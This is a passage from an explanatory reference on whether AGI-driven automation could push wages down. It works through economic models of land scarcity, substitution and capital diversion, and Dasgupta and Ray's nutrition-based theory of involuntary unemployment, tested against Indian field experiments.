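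Faster research could raise pay without any such limit. If machines also do science, better technology makes each unit of capital more productive, and labor, which earns the same as capital, benefits equally. Restrepo's extension to science implies the same. Wages then grow even as labor's share of income approaches zero, unless a fixed resource such as land prevents it.

### Well-paid jobs for fewer people

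In both models, people can still do a task after it is automated, and they earn whatever the machine's work is worth. This gives wages a floor. The model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) has no such floor. The paper is mainly about when automation can fund its own expansion without workers' savings, but it also covers what happens to labor income as machines take over almost every task.

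In one model, a job is a bundle of core tasks, and an employer needs a person as long as machines cannot do at least one of them. If every job has five core tasks, assigned at random, 41 percent of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and about 5 percent do when machines can do 99 percent.

From then on, the number of human jobs falls at the same rate as the number of tasks left to people. Other things equal, total labor income also falls at that rate, so average pay per remaining job can hold steady. If AI makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, average pay can even rise without limit while total labor income still goes to zero. Total labor income avoids going to zero only if these productivity gains, together with investment, keep pace with the loss of tasks.

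High pay per job would be misleading if as many people as before wanted to work. Edhan and Hellman note that the wage per unit of labor then goes to zero along with total labor income. Average pay per job would look high whether a few people held the remaining jobs and lived well or many shared them and earned almost nothing.

In this model, adding AI workers can raise or lower labor income, depending on how readily employers switch between people and AI. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 3 means that when human work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to AI, employers use about 3 percent less of it relative to AI. If ordinary capital receives a third of national income, adding AI workers raises labor income when the elasticity is below 3 and lowers it when the elasticity is above 3. The closer AI comes to doing exactly what people do, the more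 likely the elasticity is to exceed 3.

The wage can reach zero in this model because human labor contributes less to production as automation spreads, and nothing once automation is complete. The model's workers cannot return to an automated task by offering to do it for the price of the compute they would save. Real workers might be able to, depending partly on how firms rebuild their workplaces. A person can still do accounts by hand, but a warehouse designed for robots may have aisles too narrow to walk down.

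## How could pay fall below the cost of living while the economy grows?

Total pay holds up in Restrepo's model because compute and human skill are the only things in short supply. Production also needs land, energy and minerals, which investment cannot readily increase. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that shortages of these resources could push pay down even in a booming economy. If machine workers multiply while the amount of land stays fixed, each worker, human or machine, has less land to work with and adds less to output.

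Better technology can make up for this crowding, but Barnett expects technical progress to slow as it nears physical limits. Firms would still add machine workers as long as each produced more than it cost to run, so pay would keep falling toward that running cost. That cost could be far below human subsistence, and the Malthusian floor would no longer keep wages from falling that low.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares the age of AGI with two earlier eras. In the Malthusian era, the population grew but land remained scarce. During the industrial era, labor was scarce relative to the growing number of machines, and its average return rose to about 20 times subsistence. With AGI and capable robots, factories could also produce substitutes for human workers. Korinek thinks wages might then fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food.

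### A small economy with a fixed amount of land

A simple formula shows how growth and falling pay can go together:

output = √(labor × land)

The economy has 100 people and 100 units of land, so it produces 100 units of output a day. Each person needs 0.2 units a day to subsist. One more worker or one more unit of land would add about 0.5 units to daily output, so the daily wage and the rent on a unit of land are both 0.5. Workers receive half of total output and landowners receive the other half.

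Now firms add 525 machine workers, each of which does exactly the work of one person. Output rises to 250, but the wage falls to 0.2, which only just covers subsistence. Rent rises to 1.25 because there are now more than six workers for each unit of land.

If it costs 0.1 a day to run and replace a machine worker, firms have a reason to keep adding them until the wage is also 0.1. That happens at 2,400 machines:

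| Machine workers | Output | Wage | Rent per unit of land | Income of a worker who owns one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 525 | 250 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 2,400 | 500 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The economy is then five times its original size, and a full day's work pays half of subsistence. Of the 500 units of output, 250 go to landowners, 240 to running the machines and 10 to the 100 human workers.

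Someone without land cannot escape the low wage by farming for themselves. Before the machines, a person could rent one unit of land, produce 1, pay 0.5 in rent and keep 0.5, the same as the wage. With 525 machines in the economy, that person would still produce 1 on the same land but owe 1.25 in rent. They would do best to rent about a sixth of a unit, which would leave them 0.2 after rent, again the same as the wage. With 2,400 machines, even the best plot size would leave only 0.1. People who tried to set up Restrepo's zone without AGI would face the same rents.

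Someone who owns a unit of land gains from the same changes. With 525 machines, this person earns 0.2 from work and 1.25 from land, a total of 1.45, up from 1.0. If each of the 100 people owned one unit, everyone would be better off despite the lower wage, but if ten people owned all the land, the other 90 would be at the edge of subsistence.

Barnett makes the same distinction between wages and welfare, and thinks people could live comfortably on investments, government payments and charity. He and two colleagues at an AI company working toward full automation develop the point in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They expect most people to become much richer even if wages collapse, since most families own some assets and rich countries already redistribute a lot of income. They acknowledge that people with almost no assets might starve, but consider this risk quite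 small for citizens of rich democracies.

Land rents might not rise as reliably as they do in the example, where land is an input to everything. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models land as something people use directly, such as living space. In that model, rents rise only if people spend less on the goods that automation has made cheap, which leaves them more to bid for land. If the price of those goods halves and people buy 50 percent more, total spending on them falls by a quarter and rents rise. If people buy three times as much, spending rises by half and rents fall. Lower rents would reduce the wage a worker needs to subsist.

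### How likely is it, and how soon?

Barnett guesses that human wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He did not use a model to produce these numbers, but they allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to let AGI make management decisions.

The nearer forecast depends largely on whether technology improves fast enough to offset the effect of additional machine workers on wages. In the example, the wage would have stayed at 0.5 after the 525 machines arrived if technology had made everything 2.5 times as productive. More generally, to keep pay steady in this economy, productivity has to grow in proportion to the square root of the workforce, including machines. If that workforce doubled every year, technology would need to improve by 41 percent a year.

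Barnett thinks technological progress could keep wages from falling for many years after AGI, since AGIs would also do research. He argues from physical limits that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think that growth must end someday, but it is very little evidence about the next century.

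Another uncertainty is how much fixed resources matter. The example gives landowners half of all income, far more than in a modern economy. The economist Philip Trammell notes that natural resources receive a fairly small share of output today, and concludes that crowding is a weak force near current conditions. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) argues more broadly that we cannot determine from economic theory alone whether full automation would raise or lower pay.

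How far the wage falls depends heavily on land's share of income. If land received 10 percent of income instead of 50, and all other inputs (people, machines and equipment) grew 6.25-fold, as labor did in the example, the wage would fall by 17 percent instead of 60. A 60 percent fall would require the other inputs to grow about 9,500-fold. That would take about 13 years if they doubled annually, but centuries at ordinary rates of economic growth.

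This calculation may be too reassuring, because the formula holds land's share of income constant however scarce land becomes. If firms found it hard to use less land or energy per machine, land's share would rise and wages would fall faster.

### Could energy and land expand too?

Few resources are completely fixed. Korinek notes that high land prices have led to land-saving inventions such as skyscrapers, that nuclear fusion might make energy more plentiful, and that machines might eventually settle beyond Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, with better mining technology, the world would have enough copper to use 100 times as much primary energy as it does now.

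The same paper also estimates that, at a price of about $100,000 for the best humanoid robots, a stock of robots might earn enough to pay for its own doubling in six months. At that pace, the number of robots would grow 100-fold in less than three and a half years. A hundredfold increase in energy would therefore sustain the growth for only a few years unless robots also became much more efficient. A shortage of power would slow the growth, but it would also make electricity expensive for people.

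Low pay may not matter if machines make everything cheap. In an example from AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a shoemaker earns less because machines make shoes cheaply, but might still buy more with an hour's work because other goods are cheaper too.

The cost of living depends on the price of necessities such as food, which takes land to grow. The article reports that corn costs about 10 cents a pound when it leaves an American farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for processing, transport and retail, which machines could make cheaper. Food prices could therefore fall a long way before land becomes the main cost, at least as long as land rents stay near their current level.

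### What if investors build more equipment?

Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* is partly a reply to Barnett. Tabarrok accepts that adding a large number of AI workers would lower wages if nothing else changed, but argues that it would also make investment more profitable, and that the new investment would give workers more equipment and raise their pay.

If we replace the 100 units of land in the earlier example with 100 units of equipment, adding 525 machine workers still lowers the wage from 0.5 to 0.2. But it also raises what each unit of equipment earns from 0.5 to 1.25, so investors build more. When there are 625 units, one for each human or machine worker, the wage is back at 0.5 and output has reached 625.

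The wage recovers because this economy has constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying every input by some number multiplies output by the same number. Barnett imagines a second Earth identical to ours, which would double the world's output without lowering anyone's productivity. If we can double labor and equipment but not land, output less than doubles. Economists call this decreasing returns to scale, and it keeps the wage low in the land example.

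In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) give a more formal version of the argument from investment. Automation has the same two opposing effects on pay in their model as in Korinek and Suh's, but investment responds until the interest rate returns to its original level, and in the long run the productivity gain outweighs the other effect. The argument is weaker if production is limited by something investors cannot build.

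Investment also takes time to catch up. Barnett notes that the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project. AGIs might help build railroads faster, but they would still need permits and land. Tabarrok concedes that wages could stay depressed for a long time if the stock of equipment grows slowly, and might never fully recover if the best factory sites are already taken.

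### How closely must machines resemble people?

Tabarrok's other main objection is that AI will not be a perfect substitute for human labor. A perfect substitute would have to replace the same number of people in every job. An AI that could replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists would not qualify. Tabarrok adds that even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2.

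Trammell combines this question with the one about returns to scale. His conclusions for average pay, when machines are plentiful and capable of producing everything, are as follows:

| When all labor and equipment double | Machines are perfect substitutes | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Pay falls | Pay could rise or fall |
| Output doubles | Pay could rise or fall | Pay rises |
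| Output more than doubles | Pay rises | Pay rises |

One of his formulas shows why imperfect substitution helps wages. If output is (√machines + √people)², 100 people with no machines produce 100 and earn 1 each. With 10,000 machines, output is 12,100 and each person earns 11, even though labor's share of income has fallen to about 9 percent.

Under the same formula, the wage in the land economy stays at 0.5 no matter how many machines firms add, because the benefit of working with machines that have different strengths exactly offsets the crowding. The formula's elasticity is 2, which is the threshold when landowners receive half of income. More machines lower pay if the elasticity is higher than the threshold and raise it if the elasticity is lower. If landowners receive a tenth of income, the threshold is 10. Edhan and Hellman found the same kind of threshold for ordinary capital.

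So if AI substituted for human workers no better than college graduates substitute for other workers, Barnett's argument would fail even in an economy where land is very important. But that comparison is probably wrong for AGI. In the earlier example of paperwork and repairs, compute was not a perfect substitute by Tabarrok's definition, yet once it did some of both jobs, each person earned exactly what 4 units of compute earned. If a shortage of land then made compute less valuable, human pay would fall too.

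Readers of Tabarrok's essay also questioned his claim that horses suffered because they closely resembled engines. One commenter pointed out that, unlike engines, horses can find their own food, heal and reproduce. Another noted that horses did well when railroads first spread, because trains made horses' work more productive, and lost out only when engines took over the remaining jobs.

Tabarrok says he would worry if robotics advanced rapidly while AI's intelligence stagnated. In that case, fairly expensive robots with humanlike abilities could take many jobs without speeding up research or making society much richer. AI Frontiers similarly warns that machines only slightly better than people could take workers' jobs without making goods much cheaper.

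### Capital that does not need workers

Pay can also collapse when no resource is in fixed supply, if investors can earn more from other investments than from equipping workers. Trammell says that people trained in economics often overlook this because they treat all capital as the same.

The economy in the earlier example has 100 people, 100 units of equipment and a wage of 0.5. Each unit of equipment also earns 0.5. Then someone invents an automated plant that needs no workers and earns 1.25 per unit of capital. Investors move their money out of workers' equipment until only 16 units are left for the 100 workers, at which point equipment is scarce enough to earn 1.25 too. Total output grows from 100 to 145, but the wage falls to 0.2.

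More saving would not raise the wage, because the new capital would also go into automated plants. Technology that makes people more productive would raise it. If each worker became 2.5 times as effective, the wage would return to 0.5. In a toy model from the online discussion *Learning more from horse employment history*, human labor eventually becomes obsolete if technology that helps human workers improves by 1 to 2 percent a year while full automation improves by 10 percent or more.

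The idea that profitable machines can hurt workers by diverting capital is two centuries old. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo admits that he changed his mind about machinery. He had thought it benefited every class, apart from the inconvenience of moving between jobs, but he came to believe that workers' fear of machines "is not founded on prejudice and error".

His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes to paying workers. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 remains to pay workers. His capital is still worth £20,000 and he expects the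 same profit, so he has no reason to regret the change, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

Total output falls in Ricardo's example, but the economist Nassau Senior wrote in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that he knew of no case in which inanimate machinery had reduced a country's annual output. Britain's yearly use of raw cotton, for instance, had grown from less than 100,000 pounds before the spinning jenny to 190 million. Senior argued that the harm in Ricardo's example came from the cost of building the machine, and that a sufficiently productive machine would have increased the goods available to workers.

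Senior made an exception for horses because they eat food that could feed workers. Ricardo had described a farmer who employs 100 men and finds it profitable to replace 50 of them with horses, which eat the food those men would have received. Even if the farm's total output rose, he wrote, the demand for labor could fall. Senior described a 500-acre estate where 50 families grew just enough to feed themselves. The landlord might turn it into a single farm on which ten families and ten horses produced food for 30 families. The land would then support fewer people but leave a large surplus for its owner. Senior believed that such changes were causing much of the distress in Ireland at the time, though he expected better farming to eventually make up for it.

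Data centers and robots resemble Senior's horses more than his spinning jennies because they need electricity and land that people could otherwise use, much as horses need grain.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought that inventions usually arrived gradually and that their owners mostly paid for them out of new savings, without taking money away from existing jobs. Cheaper goods would also make it easier to save, and the additional capital would eventually employ more people. If a country rejected machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. His argument depends on his stated premise that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which AGI would make false.

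Krugman credits Ricardo with anticipating his October 2026 argument about data centers. He cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. By his rough calculation, that capital will employ ten million fewer people than it would have in other uses. He expects the lower demand for labor to hold down wages and strengthen the owners of capital, rather than raise unemployment by ten million.

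The likely effect on pay is far smaller than the collapse in the examples. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so if the displaced workers found work elsewhere and shared the existing equipment, each worker would have about 6 percent less of it. In a standard model where capital receives a third of income, that would lower wages by around 2 percent, not counting any gains to workers from using AI.

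## How can a competitive market shut willing workers out?

In the models so far, anyone who will accept a low enough wage can get a job. In poor countries this often seems untrue. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani report in *Labor Rationing* (2021) that landless Indian men of prime working age, who live mainly by selling their labor, had paid work only 45.7 percent of the time in 2009. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether such people cannot find jobs or are busy with something else, such as running a market stall.

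It is puzzling that willing workers who cannot find jobs do not undercut the people who have them. A hungry man whose neighbor works for $3 a day could offer to do the same work for $2.90. Employers would save money by hiring him, and the wage would fall until everyone who wanted a job had one.

Harvey Leibenstein proposed an explanation in 1957. People who eat badly get less work done, so if lower pay makes workers weaker, an employer may save nothing by hiring the cheapest applicant. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray built this idea into a model of a whole economy. Its markets are fully competitive, with no union, minimum wage or dominant employer, yet some people get no work while others just like them are hired.

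### Why the cheapest worker is not a bargain

Labor power is the useful work a person delivers in an hour, and it depends on how well fed and healthy they are. The body uses most of its food to maintain itself. *Dynamic Equilibria with Unemployment Due to Undernourishment* (Ray and Streufert, 1990) cites an estimate that a very active male farm worker needs 2,600 calories a day for maintenance and only 900 more for his work. If he ate a quarter less, almost nothing would be left for work, and he could keep working only by losing weight.

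The first part of a wage therefore buys no work at all. Suppose a laborer without land or savings lives entirely on his pay, and that the amount he gets done in a day depends on it like this:

| Daily wage | Tasks done in a day | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 4 | 50 cents |
| $2.50 | 8.5 | 29 cents |
| $3.00 | 12 | 25 cents |
| $4.00 | 14.5 | 28 cents |

Of these wages, the employer pays the least per task at $3, which economists call the efficiency wage. A job-seeker who offers to work for $2 would do only a third as much as his neighbor does for $3, so each task would cost the employer twice as much.

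He could offer to work for the going wage of $3 instead, but he can't beat it, so no employer has a reason to replace the neighbor with him. Employers won't create an extra job for him either, because they have already hired up to the point where the last worker adds $3 of output.

If *λ*(*w*) is the labor power that a wage *w* buys, the employer wants to maximize *λ*(*w*)/*w*. At the efficiency wage, which achieves this, *λ*′(*w*) = *λ*(*w*)/*w*, so 1 percent more pay buys 1 percent more work. Below that wage, a 1 percent raise buys more than 1 percent more work, so it more than covers its cost. Above it, the same raise buys less than 1 percent more work. Economists can therefore check the theory against data on how strongly work responds to pay.

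This reasoning assumes that the worker spends his whole wage on his own food. A worker who shares his wage with three children needs more than $3 to do 12 tasks, and an employer cannot easily make sure that he spends the money on his own meals.

### Why people with land are cheaper to hire

Suppose another laborer also receives $1 a day in rent from a small field. On a wage of $2 he has $3 to spend on food, so he does 12 tasks, and each costs the employer 17 cents. The two men have the same strength and skill, but the landless man costs 50% more per task because his wage must cover all his food.

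In *Malnutrition and Poverty Traps*, Dasgupta (2015) writes that people with unearned income outbid others for jobs. They are not necessarily paid less. Employers compete for them too, so a landowner usually gets the same rate per task as anyone else. But if that rate falls, he can keep working after it has become too low to feed a landless person. A machine, which needs no food, could also outbid people without such income.

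Dasgupta and Ray call a person involuntarily unemployed if they cannot find work in a market that employs someone very similar to them, who is distinctly better off as a result. This can be called involuntary exclusion, since many of these people are not idle. Dasgupta assumes that those who fail to find a job live off common land or the informal economy.

The definition excludes a rich landowner who chooses to live on rent rather than work. It also excludes an unemployed person who lacks the skill for a job, because that person does not closely resemble the worker who has it.

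### An economy with two classes

A small example economy shows how workers can be shut out. It has 100 people and 300 units of land, and 50 of the people own all the land, with 6 units each. A person can do a full day's work after eating at least 1 unit of food a day, but cannot work at all on less. As in the earlier land economy, daily food output is the square root of the number of workers times the amount of land.

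If only the 50 landowners worked, another worker would add about 1.22 units of food a day. An employer could therefore profit by hiring a landless person for 1 unit, which is enough to let them work. Each new worker adds a little less than the one before, so hiring stops when 75 people have jobs and the last one adds exactly 1 unit.

Output is then 150, or 1.5 per person. Each landowner earns a wage of 1 and collects 1.5 in rent, for a total of 2.5. Of the 50 landless people, 25 work and eat 1 unit each. The other 25 are just as able and willing to work but have no job, and get only what they can beg or gather.

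One of these 25 might offer to work for 0.9 units of food, but they could not do the work on that little. Employers would hire all 100 people only if the wage fell to 0.87, and at that wage only the landowners could work, because they also have rent to live on.

The economy produces enough food for everyone to be fit to work, but the 25 lack a lawful claim to a share of it. Amartya Sen calls such a claim an entitlement.

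If the same land is divided equally, each person owns 3 units and gets 0.87 in rent and 0.87 in wages. Everyone can work, and output rises to 173, or 1.73 per person. The wage is lower than under unequal ownership and below the 1 unit a person needs, but nobody goes hungry because everyone also receives rent.

### Why the market does not correct this

Under unequal ownership, the economy wastes the labor of a quarter of its people and produces 13 percent less food than it could. Yet nobody can profitably put them to work, because the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

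This is because each additional worker has to eat at least 1 unit of food but adds slightly less than 1 to output. If all 25 had jobs, they would add 23.2 units and eat 25. The missing 1.8 units would have to come from people who already have enough.

Full employment would cost the landowners only 1.4 percent of their total income of 125. They could achieve it by letting the wage fall to 0.87 and topping up each landless worker's pay by 0.13. The top-ups would cost 6.7 units, but the landowners would recover 4.9 of them because their combined income from wages and rent rises when more people work the land. They would still lose 1.8 units, and a single employer who hired one more person at a wage of 1 would also lose, so no voluntary trade brings about full employment.

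Economists who call competitive markets efficient usually mean Pareto-efficient. An outcome can meet this standard while people starve, if feeding them would make someone else worse off.

### What changes as land becomes more plentiful

Dasgupta and Ray found three regimes, depending on how much land the economy has. The same 100 people go through all three if the amount of land changes and the same 50 people always own it:

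| Units of land | Landless people with jobs (of 50) | Wage | Output | Output if everyone owned the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 0.61 | 61 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 141 |
| 300 | 25 | 1 | 150 | 173 |
| 400 | 50 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 900 | 50 | 1.5 | 300 | 300 |

With fewer than 200 units of land, the wage is too low to feed anyone who depends on it, so only landowners work. With 75 units, for example, they earn 0.61 a day and live on that and their rent.

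Between 200 and 400 units of land, some of the landless have jobs. More land creates more jobs for them but does not raise pay, because employers have no need to offer more than 1 as long as anyone is waiting for work at that wage.

Above 400 units of land, everyone has a job and more land raises the wage. Undercutting works normally here, because a person who accepts slightly less than the going wage can still eat enough to work. Dasgupta remarks that market fundamentalists implicitly have this case in mind.

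The last column of the table shows when the distribution of land matters. With 100 units or more, everyone could work if the land were divided equally. With 400 or more, everyone works even though half of them own nothing. Between those amounts, full employment is possible but depends on how the land is divided. Dasgupta and Ray (1987), in *Inequality as a Determinant of Malnutrition and Unemployment*, proved a similar result for their more general economy. When its total assets are neither large nor small, some transfers from rich to poor reduce both unemployment and undernourishment and raise output.

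In a very poor economy, equality can reduce output. Dasgupta compares it to two people adrift in a boat with only enough food for one. If they share the food equally, both die, so it is more efficient to toss a coin for it. With 75 units of land, concentrated ownership keeps 50 people at work, but equal ownership would keep only about 33 at work because the food would be spread too thinly. Dasgupta notes that a very poor family may face the same choice when it decides who eats.

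### Can people save or sell their way out?

Dasgupta and Ray's 1986 model covers a single period, so nobody in it can gradually build up their strength or buy a field. Ray and Peter Streufert later developed a model that allows both. In it, people must weigh enough to work, and their weight depends on what they have eaten and how hard they have worked in the past. They can also buy and sell land but cannot borrow.

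It was unclear whether exclusion would last under these conditions. As Ray and Streufert explain, someone without work has more to gain from a field than someone with a job, because the rent might feed them well enough to be hired. That should lead poor people to acquire land, which would reduce inequality. But poor people may have to sell land to eat, while rich people can buy it without endangering their health.

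Ray and Streufert found that exclusion can last indefinitely. Their model economy has two thresholds, which correspond to the 100 and 400 units in the example. Above the lower one, output per worker is enough to keep a worker fit. Above the upper one, which is much higher, the wage alone is enough for a landless, emaciated person to recover and take a job. Between the two, the same amount of land can lead to either full employment or lasting mass unemployment, depending on who owned the land at the start. They consider this range a useful caricature of many developing countries.

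Ray and Streufert's version also deals with a weakness of the original theory, which is that employers who hire for only a few days have no obvious reason to pay an efficiency wage. Breza and colleagues found that a typical casual job in the Indian villages they studied lasted one to three days. An employer who hires someone for two days gains little from feeding them well, because most of the benefit goes to whoever hires them next week. In Ray and Streufert's version, the labor market clears without any employer having to think about a worker's diet, and the people without jobs are too weak to work and too poor to regain their strength.

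A small gift of land helps people less in this version than in the one-period example. There, giving each landless person 0.2 units of land would raise the number of people at work from 75 to about 84, and 0.46 units each, less than 8 percent of the landowners' land in total, would be enough for full employment. In *On the Perpetuation of Unemployment, Undernourishment and Inequitable Land Ownership*, an earlier version of the work, Ray and Streufert (1987) found that a small transfer to the unemployed has no lasting effect on whether they work. In one variant, they gradually use up what they were given and end up where they started. A land reform has to exceed some minimum size to reduce unemployment, and Ray and Streufert did not work out how large that is.

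### Does better food make people more productive?

The theory holds only if underfed people do noticeably more work when they eat more. This is hard to establish from ordinary surveys, because people who earn more can also afford more food.

Strauss tried to get around the problem in a 1986 study of farm households in Sierra Leone. He estimated how much a family's harvest depended on its calorie intake, land and hours of work. Because a good harvest also lets a family eat more, he used only the differences in diet that he could predict from such things as local prices and household makeup. At average intakes, 1 percent more calories increased output by about a third of a percent. The effect was about half a percent for people who ate 1,500 calories a day, and little more than a tenth of a percent at 4,500.

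Heather Schofield tested the effect in an experiment with underweight cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. For five weeks, she gave some of them about 700 extra calories a day. They did better on physical and mental tests, and by the end they were working and earning roughly 10 percent more than the others. Because she chose the recipients at random, her experiment is stronger evidence than Strauss's study that food was the cause. But rickshaw drivers work for themselves, as Strauss's farmers did, so neither study shows employers turning anyone away.

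Evidence on hired workers is more mixed. Deolalikar (1988), in *Nutrition and Labor Productivity in Agriculture*, followed the same people in rural South India over time and found that neither their wages nor farm output responded to their daily calorie intake. Both responded strongly to weight relative to height, which reflects nutrition over a longer period. This fits Ray and Streufert's emphasis on body weight better than a model in which today's meal determines today's work. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie Consumption and Wages*, use a national sample to estimate that eating 10 percent more calories raises an Indian worker's daily wage by 2.5 percent, with a larger effect among the lowest paid.

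People might also adapt to eating less. The statistician P. V. Sukhatme argued that, within a wide range, the body adjusts its metabolism to its food supply without losing health or strength. If so, many people who seem underfed would be fully able to work. After reviewing the clinical studies, Dasgupta and Ray (1986), in *Adapting to Undernourishment*, concluded that any adaptation has harmful effects, including less capacity for sustained work and less resistance to disease.

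### Is the effect strong enough to keep people out of work?

Food clearly can affect how much work people can do, but the effect would have to be much stronger than these studies found to shut willing workers out. An employer gains from raising wages to feed workers only if 1 percent more pay produces at least 1 percent more work.

In 1996, Shankar Subramanian and Angus Deaton used a survey of rural households in the Indian state of Maharashtra to estimate how spending affects diet. When a household's total spending rose by 1 percent, its calorie consumption rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Households spent the rest of the money on tastier food and other goods. Even with Strauss's estimate for people on 1,500 calories a day, 1 percent more pay would produce only about a quarter of a percent more work. Most of these workers therefore earned well above the efficiency wage, and employers could have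 got cheaper work by cutting their pay. The calculation is rough because it combines data from two countries, but the result is so far below 1 percent that better measurements would probably not change the conclusion.

Subramanian and Deaton also objected that the calories a person needed for a day's activity cost less than 5 percent of the daily wage. They therefore thought it implausible that poor nutrition kept people's incomes low, rather than the other way around.

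The 5 percent leaves out the much larger amount of food that a body needs for maintenance. If maintenance and work require calories in the ratio of 2,600 to 900 that Ray and Streufert cite, all of a worker's food would still cost less than 20 percent of a day's pay. A man who finds work on fewer than half of all days would need up to two-fifths of his earnings to feed himself, and his family has to eat too. Such a budget can easily explain hunger. But someone who could get a job at that wage could afford enough food to do the work, even if the wage were a good deal lower. Schofield's result raises the same difficulty. If a modest amount of extra food raises earnings by a tenth, it is puzzling that the drivers did not buy it themselves.

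These estimates may miss the people the theory is about, because someone too weak to be worth hiring has no wage to record. The model might also fit places much poorer than Maharashtra better. Ayalew (2003) examines how farm output and earnings vary with health and diet in rural Ethiopia, and argues that poor nutrition and low productivity reinforce each other there, which can keep inequality going.

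### What happened when a quarter of the workers left

Breza and colleagues tested whether people really were unable to find jobs, whatever the cause, by removing workers from villages and watching what happened to those who stayed. Asking people is unreliable, because someone who fails to find work may spend the day weeding their own plot and tell an interviewer that they were working.

If everyone who wants a job at the going wage already has one, removing workers leaves employers short-handed, and they have to raise wages. But if ten people compete for five jobs and four of them leave, employers can still fill every job from the remaining six, so the wage stays the same.

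The experiment took place between 2014 and 2018 in 60 villages in the Indian state of Odisha. Men signed up for two to four weeks of factory work outside their village. In 30 of the villages, the researchers hired an average of 24 percent of the men who did casual labor, choosing at random from those who had signed up. In each of the other 30, they hired between one and five men. They repeated this at different times of year but skipped the two busiest months to avoid disrupting planting and harvesting.

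The effects depended on the season:

| | Busier months | Slack months |
|---|---|---|
| Local wage | Rose 5 percent | No change |
| Total employment in the village | Fell 22 percent | No change |
| Employment rate of similar men who stayed | No clear gain | Rose 38 percent |

When a quarter of the workers left in the slack months, local employers paid the same wage and hired the same amount of labor as before. Men who had signed up but stayed behind took the vacant jobs. Their employment rate rose by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal when the others came back. Breza and colleagues conclude that at least a quarter of the men's available labor had gone unsold because there were too few jobs.

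Many of these men had looked self-employed. When jobs opened up in the slack months, those who had signed up cut their self-employment by 24 percent. Across the village, households with little land worked 64 percent less on their own farms. They evidently preferred a job at the going wage and had been farming because they could not get one. Answers to a standard survey question about unemployment showed no clear change, since these people had been working all along.

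This is strong evidence of involuntary exclusion. Employers hired the men who stayed behind at the same wage as everyone else, so those men had been willing and able to do the work. The evidence does not support the idea that people without jobs are too weak to work, at least in these villages. The job shortage was also only seasonal. In the busier months, wages rose within a week, as they would in a textbook market.

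### If not hunger, what stops people from undercutting?

The slack-month results on their own are consistent with Dasgupta and Ray's model. In the example with 300 units of land, if 20 landless workers with jobs left, 20 without jobs would replace them at the same wage. Wages at other times provide the evidence against hunger as the cause.

In the busier months, the wage stayed higher even after the men returned from the factories, so employers hired fewer people. Breza and colleagues point out that if the cost of food had set the wage floor, the wage should have fallen back to its earlier level, since the villagers had been able to work for that amount only weeks before.

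Kaur (2019), in *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets*, found the same pattern across 600 Indian districts. Money wages rose when good rains increased the demand for labor, but did not fall afterward or during droughts. This reduced employment by 9 percent. Real wages did fall with inflation, because employers could keep money wages unchanged while prices rose. That is hard to reconcile with a floor set by nutrition, since employers would have to raise money wages with prices for workers to eat enough to do the job. The resistance seems to be to cuts in the money wage itself.

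Employers may also pay extra so that workers fear losing their jobs and do not slack off, a kind of efficiency wage that does not depend on food. Breza and colleagues doubt this explanation too, because employers did not raise pay when a quarter of the workers left during the slack months. When that many workers leave, the rest can find another job more easily, so employers would have to pay more to keep the threat of dismissal effective.

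A more likely explanation is that workers refuse to undercut one another. In a related experiment in the same districts, Breza, Kaur and Nandita Krishnaswamy arranged for farmers to offer villagers a day's work. At the usual wage, 26 percent accepted. At a wage 10 percent lower, 18 percent accepted when their neighbors would not find out, and far fewer did when the offer was public. Many people were willing to work for less but did not want others to know. The researchers compare this behavior to an informal union that keeps wages up for everyone.

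The two explanations imply different effects from hiring people without work. In the nutrition model, they would eat more than they added to output, so giving them jobs would leave someone else slightly worse off. If the obstacle is a shared refusal to accept wage cuts, a person without work may be willing to do a job for less than it is worth to an employer, and both could gain from a hire that this refusal prevents.

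Public jobs in the slack season might then add to output without taking workers from private employers. Breza and colleagues tested this using the rollout of India's rural employment guarantee, which offers households public work. In places and months where jobs were scarce, the program had no detectable effect on wages or private employment. Where labor was already in demand, wages rose and agricultural employment fell by almost 20 percent.

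## Does that model of exclusion carry over to an economy run by machines?

Dasgupta and Ray's model does not include machines. Adding them to the two-class example shows how cheap machines could affect people who own nothing. This extension is this reference's own illustration, not one of their results.

### Cheap machines in the two-class economy

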